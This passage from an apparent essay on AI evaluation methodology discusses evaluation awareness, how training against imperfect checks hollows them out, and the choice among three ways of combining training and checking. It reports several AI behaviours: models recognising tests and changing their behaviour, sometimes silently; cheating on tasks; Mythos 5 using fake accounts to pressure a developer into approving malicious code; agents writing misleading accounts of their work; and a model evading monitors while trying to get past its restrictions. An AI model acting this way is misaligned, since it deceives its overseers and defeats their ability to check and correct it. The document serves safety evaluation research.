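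If a model shows no bad behavior in 300 runs that resemble real use, evaluators can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behavior is below 1%. But if they trust only the 4% of runs in which the model didn't consider that it might be in a test, they have 12 runs left, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 22%. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would.

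Evaluators have sometimes decided that a pass had little value. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found no serious misalignment in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, according to the model's documentation, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, largely because it had become much better at noticing them. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on scenarios like some of the tests, so its low scores have at least two possible explanations besides good values.

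Reading the model's written reasoning can miss some of this. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without mentioning it, which researchers found by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a later measurement of the same kind, in which internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

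The effect can be in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment.

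*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. Contrary to what one might expect, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the scores in opposite directions.

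To correct for test recognition, evaluators would therefore need to know how each model interprets the test's purpose, because they can't just subtract a fixed amount from every score.

Even after a serious incident, it is hard to settle why later models behave better. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

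A failed test keeps more of its value as evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's investigation of the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

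### Using a check inside training

Training a model until it passes a check is safe if the verifier is sound, because a pass still proves that the model meets the specification, however heavily it was optimized to pass. CEGIS and certified training both depend on this. If the specification is flawed, though, training can produce a model that meets it without behaving as intended.

Some models pass an imperfect check even though they lack the property it is meant to detect. Training changes the weights until the model passes, and nothing in that process favors models that have the property. If a model that merely passes is easier to reach, training will tend to find it.

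MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) explains the difference with a search for a French speaker. One person asks strangers to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed does speak French. Another puts up a poster promising a large cash prize to the first person to ask for it in French. The first passerby gets the translation from ChatGPT and takes the money. The poster gave people a reason to find ways to pass the test without speaking French, so passing it is no longer evidence that they speak it.

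Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of training runs produce an acceptable model. Acceptable models always pass a check, and unacceptable ones pass 10% of the time:

- If the developer uses the check only to reject models, 28% of all models pass, and 71% of those are acceptable.
- If unacceptable models recognize the check and pass 90% of the time, only 22% of the models that pass are acceptable.
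- If the developer trains every model until it passes, without making any more of them acceptable, the figure is 20%. The check then provides no information.

The last case is the worst outcome, but training against an imperfect check can also make models better. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that it often does, and points out that current models are fairly well aligned in some important ways. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data is an example, since a model's judgment of what fits the constitution is an imperfect check. They could tell the training helped because they had kept other tests out of it.

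*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says that the more robust a detector is, the more useful it is for developing fixes or even for training. AI reviewers, however, currently seem easy to fool. Another Redwood essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports that AI agents sometimes write accounts of their work that convince a reviewer they accomplished something when they didn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating.

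Developers have to decide which checks to train on and which to keep out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that the checks kept out of training determine how well a developer can still measure alignment. OpenAI applies this to its models' written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehavior. The company says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, because monitoring depends on the text staying informative.

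### Three ways to combine training and checking

A developer can train one model and then check it, train many and select one that passes, or train a model to be easier to check.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Train, then check | one training run and the checks, plus repairs after a failure | the checks found no failure, and training did not aim at passing them |
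| Select among many | a training run and checks for every candidate | the same, but the result also depends on how many candidates were acceptable |
| Train for checkability | extra computing, and sometimes worse performance | a proof for some small networks, or a more informative test for a language model |

Training one model and then checking it costs least when each training run is very expensive. This approach works best for failures that are hard to hide. Checks can also continue after release, with one AI system monitoring another's actions. AISI considers this monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning.

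But monitors are missing more than they used to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in a simulated, weakly protected environment. When Mythos 5.2 tried to get past its restrictions, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The tested version had no safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

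New evidence can also make passing an earlier check less reassuring. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

A developer can select among many models without understanding why some turn out better than others. In the made-up example, the developer would need to train about 3.6 models on average to get one that passes. That is impractical if each large model must be trained from scratch, but it can be feasible if the candidates differ only in a short final stage of training.

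*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes the best case for relying on training. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

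The agents used benchmark scores to decide what to try next, so the search optimized for those benchmarks much as training would. The results on the unused benchmark and from the audits are therefore stronger evidence than the scores that guided the search. The method also needs a benchmark for each problem, so it can't be applied to failures that nobody has learned to measure.

Selection works badly when acceptable models are rare. MacDermott gives the example of a check that aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned, only about 2% of those that pass are aligned. A long run of rejections before the first pass can be a warning sign. If a check wrongly approves one unacceptable model in 100, the first pass would come at around the hundredth attempt on average even if none of the models were acceptable.

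The case for training models to be easier to check is strongest for small controllers, where faster verification can offset CT-BaB's longer training and passing verification proves something about the modeled system. Nothing comparable exists for language models, but developers can make them easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's abilities and be easier to monitor, although it takes more computing to run. Asking the model follow-up questions about its work also helped. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* studies a more structural approach, in which potentially dangerous knowledge is confined to parts of the model that developers can switch off.

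Without such efforts, models seem to be getting harder to check as they improve. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't check work the model never writes down. This is one reason Lindsey's team now works on monitoring internal activity directly.

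Of the three arrangements, only training for checkability improves the check itself, so it deserves more investment than it would get under a policy of training freely and checking later. It still needs independent tests, because a model that learns to write clear reasoning may not be writing down the reasoning that determines its actions.

Regulators also rely on checks of finished models. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to minimize the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments. That margin should allow for tests losing their independence. If a model fails a test that its developer had held back, and the developer retrains it until it passes, the test has become part of the training process and the developer needs a new one.
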